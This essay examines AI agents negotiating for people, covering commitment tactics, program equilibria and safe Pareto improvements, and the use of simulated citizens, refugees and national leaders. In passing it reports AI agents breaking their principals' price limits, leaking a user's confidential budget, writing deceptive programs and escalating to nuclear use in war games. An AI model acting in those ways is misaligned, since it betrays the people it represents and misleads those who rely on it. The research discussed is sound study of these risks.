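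Skill at haggling probably has a ceiling, because even a perfect negotiator can't get more than the other side will pay. Cheap agents could therefore become as skilled as expensive ones, but they are less likely to overcome the advantage of a retailer that has years of data on what its customers will pay.

### Minimum standards and performance records

Regulators could require every agent to meet a minimum standard, which would work well against gross errors. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. An automatic check before signing could catch most of these contracts.

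A standard requiring agents to respect their limits wouldn't do much about unequal shares. When a worthwhile deal was possible, all five models in the Yale study broke their own limits in less than 1% of negotiations. They would all meet the standard, yet they won very unequal shares. Regulators could require a minimum share instead, but an agent's share depends on its opponent, so they would have to choose a panel of opponents and update it as models improved.

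A marketplace could go further and give both sides the same agent. This would remove the gap between models but wouldn't necessarily divide the surplus equally. When o3 bargained with itself in the Yale study, the seller got 68% of the surplus. In Liang and Xu's tests, buyers got 70% on average when Qwen models bargained with themselves and 40% when OpenAI's did. Choosing a common agent would therefore favour one side, and people who write better instructions would still have an advantage.

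Published performance records would let people choose agents for themselves. The scores in *E-Commerce Bench* distinguish between 18 models, but a model can move by as many as thirteen places in the ranking when the supplier's behaviour changes. Someone relying on a single score could therefore choose an agent that does well against most sellers but badly against her landlord's agent. Records based on real deals would have another flaw, because richer users might get better terms for reasons unrelated to their agents.

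A record of each user's own results would be more useful. With the other side's cooperation, an agent company could rerun a sample of each user's negotiations with other agents in place of the user's, as Anthropic did for a whole office, and report how the results differed. Ben might learn that he paid $65 for a bicycle that other agents bought for $58 on average. The reruns would cost little, but they would have to use a copy of the seller's agent that behaved as it did in the real sale. An independent body would probably have to run them, since few companies want to tell customers that a competitor's agent would have saved them money.

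## How delegation changes the bargaining game itself

An agent can help its principal by having limited authority. If Ben knows that Ana's agent can't sell the bicycle for less than $65, he has to pay at least $65 or go without, however well his own agent haggles. Delegating is therefore a bargaining tactic as well as a way to save effort.

### The advantage of tied hands

The classic account of this tactic is *An Essay on Bargaining* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956). Schelling notes that at any price between two parties' limits, both would rather deal than walk away. Each concedes only if he expects the other not to, so one of them can win by making it impossible for himself to concede. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer merely says he won't go higher, the seller doesn't have to believe him. But suppose the buyer makes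 an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, and a seller who knows about the bet does best to accept $16,000.

Such a restriction on one's own later choices is a commitment. Schelling points out that an agent can do the same job as the bet if its instructions are very hard to change and the other side can see them. Ben still gains a little by paying $65 and nothing by walking away, so he pays. An ordinary price floor does not have this effect, because Ben doesn't know about it and Ana can lower it.

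Asking the principal when in doubt and using judgement on her behalf usually make an agent better, but both conflict with commitment. If Ana's agent can message her for permission to accept $60, Ben has a reason to hold out for $60. Once Ben has refused $65 and offered $60, a loyal agent with any discretion would accept, because that would be in Ana's interest. Ben would expect this and never pay $65. To commit Ana, the agent has to follow its instruction even when breaking it would help her.

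Ana also takes a risk, because she doesn't know Ben's limit. Suppose she knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $90. Her average gain from a fixed price p is (p − 40)(90 − p)/50, which is highest at $65. At that price, half of the worthwhile deals fail and a quarter of the possible surplus is lost.

### When both agents have fixed limits

Ben can use the same tactic by sending an agent that cannot pay more than $45. The table shows what Ana and Ben gain in each case, with Ana's gain first, assuming two flexible agents would settle at $55.

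| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent cannot exceed $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent is flexible | $15, $15 | $5, $25 |
| Ana's agent cannot go below $65 | $25, $5 | $0, $0 |

If one of them commits first and the other finds out in time, the other does best to stay flexible. If both commit, there is no sale and they lose the whole $30. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. When neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 2/3. The sale then fails in 4/9 of cases, and each gains about $8.33 on average, compared with $15 if both stay flexible.

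Schelling imagined two people who each sign and post a binding letter before receiving the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a similar case between AIs in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may therefore lock in the demand before learning that the other has too. An escape clause, such as "unless the other side has already committed", doesn't necessarily help, because an opponent who knows about it can exploit it by demanding more.

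Deadlock is less likely if backing down carries a penalty but is still possible. In the model from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, although the model also has equilibria in which agreement is delayed.

### Visible and hidden instructions

How much a commitment achieves depends on who can see it. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games that principals play through agents whose contracts are common knowledge, which means everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. They proved that every Pareto-optimal outcome (one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) can become the only equilibrium without empty threats. Visible contracts can therefore prevent waste, but the theorem doesn't predict a price, because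 every sale between $40 and $70 is Pareto-optimal.

Now suppose that Ben can't see the instructions. His offers can't depend on them, so a hidden limit of $65 gains Ana nothing and may lose her a sale at $60. She would do better without the limit. Ben can work this out too, so he has no reason to believe an agent that says it can't go below $65. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent. Katz added that these conditions typically fail. For example, if sellers usually motivate their agents with a large bonus for a high price, a buyer can expect a tough agent without reading the contract.

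The assumption of visible contracts doesn't hold for language-model agents, since their instructions are normally private. They also work without a bonus, which seems to bring them closer to the case where hidden instructions achieve nothing. Instructions sometimes leak. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. But if Ana's agent appears to reveal that it can't go below $65, Ben can't tell whether this is a leak or a bluff.

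The model may not follow even a genuine instruction. In the Yale experiments, for example, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 for less than its minimum. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) cites other studies in which agents built on popular models behaved almost at random. A separate program that blocks any sale below $65 would be more convincing than a sentence in a prompt. Ben would still need proof that the program is running and that Ana can't switch it off, and only a marketplace with suitable rules could give him that proof.

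Ana may be able to make a weak commitment through her choice of model. If Ben knows that she is using o3 and that o3 concedes slowly, he may expect a hard bargain, but he can't rule out that she told it to be generous.

### Programs that read each other

Commitments can also help both sides if each side's commitment depends on the other's. In the earlier example of costly upgrades, Ana and Ben each end up with $11 instead of $15 if both buy a better agent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by upgrading, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither upgraded. They face the choice only once, so neither can punish the other later.

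Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how players can cooperate when they act through computer programs that can read each other's text. Suppose Ana and Ben submit the same program, which compares the two texts and buys the upgrade only if they differ. The texts match, so neither upgrades and each gains $15. If Ana submits anything else, the texts differ, Ben's program buys the upgrade, and she gets at most $11. The pair is a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing programs.

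Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. As with visible contracts, this allows too many outcomes to determine a price. One pair of identical programs could sell the bicycle at $41 and another pair at $69, so Ana and Ben would still have to agree on which program to copy.

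The theorem assumes that everyone writes in an agreed language, that every program finishes, and that each program can read the others exactly as they will run. A language-model agent consists of a model, a private brief and the surrounding software, and outsiders can seldom read any of these. Even with full access, the copying trick would be impractical because Ana's and Ben's briefs differ substantially. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even one irrelevant change, such as a comment in the code, makes the program defect.

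Researchers have since designed programs that don't need an exact match. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. This approach suits short programs much better than large neural networks. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 runs on average, and both cooperate.

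Simulation seems the best fit for language models because it works even on programs that nobody can interpret, but a model may act differently in the simulation than in the real negotiation. Ben's agent would also need a working copy of Ana's agent, including her brief. That access would make her agent's commitments believable, but it would also expose information she needs to keep confidential to bargain, since Ben's agent could test offers on the copy until it found the lowest price she would take.

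Partial openness may be enough for some cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) let each program see only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. If the distribution reveals nothing, the players are back in the original game. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation increased with transparency. A language model could also write a short, readable program to play for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models do this, and the models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs.

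### Keeping the bargaining and removing the war

Programs that enforce a particular deal are hard to agree on when each side hopes to win. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that help both sides without settling who wins. In their example, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each can choose whether to demand the desert and whether to raise a military. The table gives the value of each outcome to the two countries, with Aliceland's first.

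| Aliceland's choice (rows), Bobbesia's choice (columns) | Demand, military | Refrain, military | Demand, no military | Refrain, no military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, military | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, military | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no military | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no military | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off raising a military whatever the other does, so only the four outcomes in which both raise one matter. Each country wants to demand the desert while the other refrains, but if both demand it, they fight a devastating war. The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and can't predict what the commissions will do.

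The parliaments can still improve matters by giving their commissions new instructions. The commissions may not raise a military, and they must treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each country, although without armies it is really worth 1. They now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries still get 2 and 0 if one commission demands and the other refrains, and 1 each if both refrain. But if both demand, the countries get 1 each instead of −3. This is a safe Pareto improvement, because neither country is worse off however the commissions play.

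The commissions must act as if a clash were worth −3. If they acted on the true values, each would do better to demand the desert no matter what the other did, so both would demand it and get 1. A country that would otherwise have won 2 would lose from the change. The instructions must also be conditional, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5. Each parliament tells its commission to play the new game if the other side has given matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with its military. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions form a program equilibrium, provided that the original way of playing would give each country at least the lowest payoff that the other can hold it to.

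The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for language models. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* found that agents tended to cooperate when given several rounds and a context in which one side's gain was not the other's loss, and that results depended on the prompt and the model. A model might well demand the desert more readily when the prompt describes a diplomatic quarrel "worth −3" than when it describes a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that context can influence play but leave it out of their model.

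The Center on Long-Term Risk raises further problems. A side that expects conflict to do little damage may make larger demands from the start. Its opponent could accept the improvement on the condition that those demands stay what they would have been without it, but would then need to verify how an agent would have behaved in a situation that never arose. The parties might also disagree about which of several improvements to adopt, which would recreate the bargaining problem. The Center adds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, so an AI delegate might rule out a safe improvement by committing to something else too early.

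### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Aliceland also has to know that Bobbesia's commission really treats a harmless clash as a disaster. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note that knowing this requires a lot of insight into how the delegate decides. They propose commitments that an observer can check from what the parties do. In a "token game", the players first agree what they will really do for each combination of moves, then write down their moves, which mean nothing in themselves.

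*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to this scheme. In its version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which she would never do on her own. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player 0.

| Moves the players choose | Value in the original game | Value in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
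| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which both actually dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Every value in the token game is half the original value plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as in the original game, and neither has to pretend that an outcome is worse than it is.

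This method can't help in the desert dispute. When one country gets 2 and the other 0, no available outcome gives either of them more without giving the other less, so both values have to stay the same. But if a rule multiplies every value by one number and adds another, and it keeps 0 and 2 the same, it also keeps −3 the same. The method can't help Ana and Ben either, because they divide a fixed $30 whenever they trade. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that improvements become possible in nearly all games if the players can sell a contract whose value depends on the result, but an outsider has to be willing to buy it. For simple haggling over a price, the remaining option is to change what the delegates care about, which is much harder to check.

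### Loyal agents that fail together

In the bicycle game, Ana and Ben ended up empty-handed even though each agent did exactly what its principal told it to. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish two ways delegation can go wrong. A control problem arises when an agent doesn't act as its principal wants, and a cooperation problem arises when agents work badly together. Either can come from a lack of alignment, meaning that preferences differ, or from a lack of capability.

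In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion costs each car 3, and if both take the beach road, it costs each 2. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they split up, one would get 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. So even when control is perfect, meaning the cars' preferences exactly match their passengers', the passengers can do worse on average than they could have. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games nearly all the possible welfare is lost in this way.

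Agents that cooperate can also fail their principals if the principals don't control them. Two self-driving cars that coordinate perfectly may still take a passenger down the motorway when she wanted to see the sea. Even agents that share their principals' preferences and cooperate perfectly may not achieve the greatest total benefit. They will reach an outcome in which neither principal can do better without the other doing worse, but they may give one principal's gains more weight than the other's, because each agent's loyalty to its own principal doesn't determine how to weigh those gains against each other.

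Sourbut and colleagues tested this on randomly generated games, varying one factor at a time and keeping the other three at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The principals' average welfare rose with each factor, and alignment mattered more than capability in small games, where coordination is easy. Alignment was also much easier than capability to estimate from observed behaviour. Watching agents only when they act together doesn't show how well each would do alone. Scoring a single agent against a fixed opponent is therefore weak evidence of how two good agents would fare against each other.

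### Choosing a delegate harsher than oneself

Schelling's argument implies that a principal may want an agent whose preferences differ from the principal's own. In his example, a car insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver who settles out of court, because the company has to protect its reputation for later accidents. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* lists salespeople, lawyers and sports agents among the delegates whom people use strategically. Sourbut and colleagues, by contrast, treat an agent's departure from its principal's preferences as a fault, and they don't focus on how principals choose agents in response to each other.

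Suppose Ana would come down to $55 if Ben told her about his repair club in person. Instead, she sends an agent that can't go below $65 and makes sure Ben knows about the limit. She hasn't lied, because the limit is real. But Ben pays $10 more only because she arranged to be unable to respond to him. She also avoids refusing him herself, and may feel less responsible for the refusal.

In her defence, Ben still gains from the sale, and she could have asked for $65 face to face. Someone who always gives in may also need a harsh delegate to get a reasonable price. That justifies using one to make up for a weakness, but not to demand as much as the other side can bear. It might help to ask whether she would defend the price to Ben in person. A shy seller might refuse even if the price were fair, so her reason for refusing matters too.

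Large organisations can probably use this tactic more easily than individuals. Schelling observed that a party with many other negotiations can say that conceding in one would weaken its position in the rest. A retailer whose agent makes a thousand similar sales a day can say this believably, but a shopper buying one sofa can't. The retailer also knows that the shopper's agent can reach her at any moment.

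Competition limits what anyone can gain by commitment. If Ben can get a similar bicycle for $60, Ana's agent loses the sale by holding out for $65. Anger limits it too. Schelling acknowledged that the seller of the house might refuse $16,000 out of spite, and Oesterheld and Conitzer note that many people's sense of fairness seems to commit them to resisting unfair treatment. This protects them, because opponents who expect them to walk away will ask for less. An agent told only to get Ben the bicycle for no more than $70 would pay $65 without resentment, so Ben may be easier to exploit through his agent than in person. He could tell it to refuse lopsided deals, but this would protect him only if Ana knew about the instruction and believed it.

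## Simulated citizens, states and organisations

Governments, companies and researchers also consult AI models of people who have not appointed an agent. Suppose a town council is considering closing its high street to cars. It could ask the 20,000 residents, or have a language model answer for each of them, which would make the residents simulated stakeholders. Whether the council wrongs them would depend both on how well the model's answers match the residents' own and on what the council does with those answers.

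### How to simulate a group

The simplest method is a role description. Researchers assign a model a role, such as leader of a country or spokesperson for an environmental group, list its aims and prompt it to choose its next action. Researchers usually build simulated publics from demographic data, a method called silicon sampling. The model receives a few facts about a person, such as her age, sex and education, and fills in a questionnaire as that person. Software repeats this for thousands of people, often many times each. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) started from 9,249 real survey respondents and generated 60 sets of answers for each, or 554,940 in total.

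Developers can give an agent interviews or documents about the group, or train it on real people's answers. Park and colleagues found that interviews help a great deal with familiar questions, but someone has to reach and interview the people first.

### From forecasting to replacement

The council could use its simulated residents to forecast how many people will object to the closure. It could also use them to represent absent people, for example by showing a simulated wheelchair user at a planning meeting that no disabled resident attends. Or it could cancel the public consultation and act on the simulated result.

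Forecasting how residents will respond needs the least justification and has the best evidence. Residents can still speak for themselves, and their actual response will expose a bad prediction. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects in social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Other work it cites found blind spots on sensitive subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms.

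Using agents to speak for absent people needs more justification. If planners consult a simulated wheelchair user, they will probably take its answers as the view of wheelchair users, who may disagree. They may also stop looking for a disabled resident to invite.

A council needs the most evidence if it cancels the consultation and relies on the simulation instead. If the simulated residents approve a road closure that the real ones would reject, nothing will reveal the mistake before the road closes. Residents also lose their chance to take part, even if the simulation is right. A council could easily drift from forecasting a consultation to replacing it, since the same software can do both.

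### Six parties to a development project

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had language models play the parties to a development project. Their main game adapts a classroom exercise about building a sports complex by the sea. The six parties include the company proposing the project, its funder, environmental campaigners, and nearby cities that fear losing tourists. They negotiate over five issues, such as ecological damage and compensation for the other cities. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

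Each party gives every option a secret score and has a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum of at least five of the six parties, including the company and the funder. After 24 turns of discussion, the company's agent makes a final proposal. With the best instructions, GPT-4 agents succeeded in 81% of games and satisfied all six parties in 33%.

A developer might want to rehearse a real consultation this way. But *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) found that the company's agent could propose an acceptable deal after reading the public description of the game, without talking to the other five agents. Using GPT-4o Mini, it succeeded in nine games out of ten, compared with eight out of ten when all six agents talked. A random proposal would have succeeded about 11% of the time, since 77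 of the 720 deals were acceptable.

Ten games are too few to show which method is better, but the conversation seems to have added little. The company's agent could guess from the name "Environmental League" that this party would oppose ecological damage. The other agents also didn't vote on the final deal, because the software accepted it on each agent's behalf if it met that agent's minimum.

A rehearsal like this could remind a developer of an obvious interest that the plan ignores. It is less likely to reveal anything surprising about a particular group. A real environmental league might care most about floodlights disturbing birds, but if lighting is not among the five issues, the simulated league can't get lighting into the deal.

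### Brazilian voters and Swiss parties

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested how well language models could predict citizens' policy choices. They used data from 267 volunteers who made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The pairs came from a set of 67 policies in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation. The four best models were right 69–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

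The models usually beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. This is a weak baseline, because a model could beat it just by learning that nearly everyone likes certain proposals, without learning anything about individuals. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a thesis that includes this study, reports that the models' estimates of each policy's popularity hardly depended on which demographic facts they received, which gives some reason to suspect that this happened.

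Those estimates were still useful. The real choices of about 13 volunteers explained roughly 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised that share to about 75%. The benefit shrank with larger samples of real people.

The researchers also had a more ambitious use in mind, AI proxies that might one day vote for citizens. In that use, it matters whose votes the models get wrong. All six predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates. Suppose 48 of 100 voters are liberals who support a policy and 52 are conservatives who oppose it. If proxies are right about 80% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives, they cast 54 votes for the policy and 46 against, and the minority wins. Some models also gave inconsistent answers in more than 30% of cases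 when the order of the two policies was swapped. The thesis concludes that language models are not ready for full use in such a system. The models it tested are now old, but even small differences in accuracy between groups could change the result of a close vote.

The thesis also simulates organisations, modelling Swiss lawmakers from their parliamentary records between 2003 and 2023. The simulated members of each party then agree on statements about 12 proposals put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. These statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, mainly for left-wing and centrist parties. This could help voters see where a party is divided. But covering more views doesn't make the statements a better guide to what the party will do, because an official communication is meant to give the position the party will defend, and often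 leaves out disagreements on purpose.

### Amina and Abdalla

*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), published by the United Nations University in May, describes an experiment with two video avatars. Amina is a fictional refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and Abdalla is a fictional commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the Sudanese paramilitary group that many of the refugees fled. For each avatar, an AI agent collected dozens of surveys and reports, along with local news, social media posts, folklore and religious texts. When someone asks a question, the software finds relevant passages, a language model writes an answer and the avatar speaks it.

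Albrecht asked Amina 20 questions from four surveys that were not in her collection, and 16 of her answers matched the real ones. With so few questions, her true accuracy could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A single simulated refugee also can't show how much refugees disagree with each other. Abdalla took part in a practice negotiation of ten exchanges, but Albrecht judged his answers only by whether they seemed typical of an armed group's leader.

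A mediator who practises on Abdalla isn't making claims on any real person's behalf, although a misleading Abdalla could leave the mediator badly prepared. Albrecht suggests that Amina's quick answers could also help make a case to donors about whose needs should come first, which would mean using her answers as testimony on the refugees' behalf.

*The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that aid workers and mediators at a workshop objected to AI avatars of refugees. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones can tell their own stories. Others feared that the avatars might "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a journalist asks one avatar, Amina, how she came to the camp. She describes a terrifying journey in June 2023 and says she is trying to keep her children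 safe.

The journey and the children are invented. Amina might correctly report that the camp is short of water, because that is a fact about the camp. But a refugee's account of her escape matters partly because the escape happened to her, and a summary of many accounts loses this even if every detail is typical.

Albrecht recommends giving refugee-led organisations from Darfur the power to approve or change the avatar Amina, which would bring it closer to being authorised. He also says that such avatars should complement contact with real people, but in his paper he allows them to replace older methods in some high-risk situations.

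### National leaders in war games

Simulating a hostile state mostly raises questions of accuracy, since few people think a government owes its adversary a voice in its war planning. *NATO Arctic Defense Attaché Wargame* (2026), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, explains why planners might use AI agents for this. They usually ask human experts to play the adversary, which takes a lot of resources and is hard to do on a large scale.

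Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each leader announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
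| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and twice a random accident built into the game escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to it. But no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Real leaders sometimes concede, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A government that relied on these models might conclude that its adversary would never back down, and so fail to offer it a way out.

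The simulated leaders' behaviour also varied with the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, a planner who picked a different model or added a time limit could get a very different adversary. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which has eight models play a crisis over Greenland, accordingly treats its results as evidence of how each model behaves in a given role, not of how any real state would behave.

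Neither game had human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* compared models with 107 national security experts. According to Payne, it found that the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that five models escalated in a 2024 study and that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own war game between two nuclear-armed AI players and concluded that they do not know where the escalation comes from.

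### Simulated publics for sale

Companies already sell simulated customers and survey respondents. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) mentions two such services, Synthetic Users and Synthetic Humans. If the results are wrong, a biscuit company using them to test a new label does little harm to anyone else, but a health service using them to decide what disabled patients need could do much more.

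Wang and colleagues identify two ways in which such models distort groups. One is misportrayal, in which a model describes a group as outsiders see it. This can happen because online text rarely records who wrote it, so a passage that mentions blind people may well come from someone who can see. To test for misportrayal, the researchers asked 3,200 people from 16 identity groups open questions, and had some of them answer as members of a group they did not belong to. They then checked whether four models' answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

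On questions about what it is like to belong to a group, the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of members in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. One model, answering as a person with impaired vision about the US–Mexican border, generated the phrase "may not be able to visually observe the nuances". The models' answers showed no such pattern when the task was judging whether messages were offensive.

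Flattening means that a model's answers for a group vary less than the group's own answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a model for producing the likelier text. This explanation seems incomplete, because a perfectly trained model would reproduce the group's disagreement. If 70% of a group would say yes and a model says yes with probability q, the standard training penalty averages −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Later training that steers models towards approved answers probably also makes their answers less varied.

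These models were from 2023, but newer ones still have the problem. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated Singaporean survey respondents with recent frontier models. The averages were moderately accurate, but the models understated how much people disagreed. Faster and cheaper ways of running the models matched the real responses better than slower ones, so spending more on computing doesn't necessarily help.

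A simulation can match the real level of disagreement on every question and still combine answers in ways that no real person does. Suppose half the town's residents drive to the high street and oppose closing it, and the other half don't drive there and support closing it. A simulation that draws the two answers independently gets both totals right, but half of its residents are drivers who support the closure or non-drivers who oppose it, and neither group exists in the town.

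*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured this problem using 100 questions from each of two American surveys. Kumagae and Kaneko matched each real person with the simulated person whose answers were most similar. They then found the distance within which 95% of real people had a match, and divided it by the same figure for matches between real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated people are as close as another sample of real people would be, and higher scores are worse. Kumagae works for a Japanese advertising group.

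| Source of the simulated people | Values survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, corrected to match the real totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The language models did worse than a method that draws each answer independently of the others. Some simulated people clustered around a few typical profiles, while others combined views that no real person held together. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, roughly matched the independent draws on the election survey. Showing models all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of up to three, also helped. No setting did as well as the statistical model that links pairs of questions.

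The statistical methods had an advantage because they used real answers from the people they were trying to match. But even after the language models were corrected with real totals, they did worse than the best of these methods. A council with no survey data couldn't use the statistical methods, so a language model may be its only option. The council would also have no way to tell which of its simulated residents were realistic.

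### The argument against substitution

More accurate models would not necessarily settle the matter. Suppose the council's simulation is perfect. It shows residents supporting the closure by 58% to 42%, exactly as they would have voted, and the council cancels the real vote. The argument that this still wrongs the residents has four premises:

1. The council owes residents a say in decisions that seriously affect them.
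2. Another speaker can provide a resident's say only if she has authorised that speaker or can hold it to account.
3. A simulation's resemblance to her gives it neither authority nor accountability.
4. Taking part is itself something the council owes her, apart from the information it gains from her answer.

Because of the first premise, the argument does not apply to a shop choosing a new sign. The shop owes the public no vote on the sign, so it may simulate customers freely. The third premise follows from the differences between Pitkin's senses of representation. Even if exit polls were never wrong, officials would still have to count the votes, because voters authorise nobody by answering a poll. Voters could authorise an AI system by electing it, though few have wanted to. In Tama City, near Tokyo, a candidate promising an "AI mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018, and the AI mayor received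 516 in 2022.

The second premise is too strong. Citizens' assemblies, such as France's convention on the climate, choose members by lot so that they resemble the population. Most citizens never authorised these members and can't remove them, yet many people accept them as representatives. The members are themselves citizens who will live under the decisions they recommend, and they can raise points the organisers never considered. The premise is more plausible if it also allows speakers who belong to the group and live with the same consequences. A simulated resident still doesn't qualify, because it doesn't live in the town.

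Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Someone who values voting only because it gives people what they want will see no loss when a perfect simulation gives the same result. But a resident who loses a real vote has had a chance to persuade her neighbours and has heard why they disagree. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) argues that deliberation between digital twins alone would lose both the benefits of dialogue to the social fabric and people's power to shape their society. If the debate were simulated too, the real residents still wouldn't hear the arguments, and they would have to obey a decision that nobody had tried to justify to them.

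This may not matter much for the day of the rubbish collection, but it matters more for a road closure that could ruin a shop. The council also couldn't know that its simulation was perfect without asking the residents, and it could keep rewording the instructions and rerunning the simulation until it liked the result.

### When asking people is difficult

Albrecht replies that the realistic alternative to a simulation is often no information. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, in-person surveys were dangerous and too slow. A simulation of villagers that predicted families would resist a new burial rule could have saved lives, even if no village had authorised the simulation. The argument against substitution is weak here because nobody loses a say they could otherwise have had.

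The reply is weaker when asking people is expensive but possible. Albrecht could measure Amina's accuracy only because surveyors had already questioned refugees, so it was possible to ask at least some of them. Cheap simulations may also make it harder to get money for real surveys. An aid agency that relies on a simulation in an emergency should at least tell donors that the answers did not come from refugees, and ask the refugees once it can.

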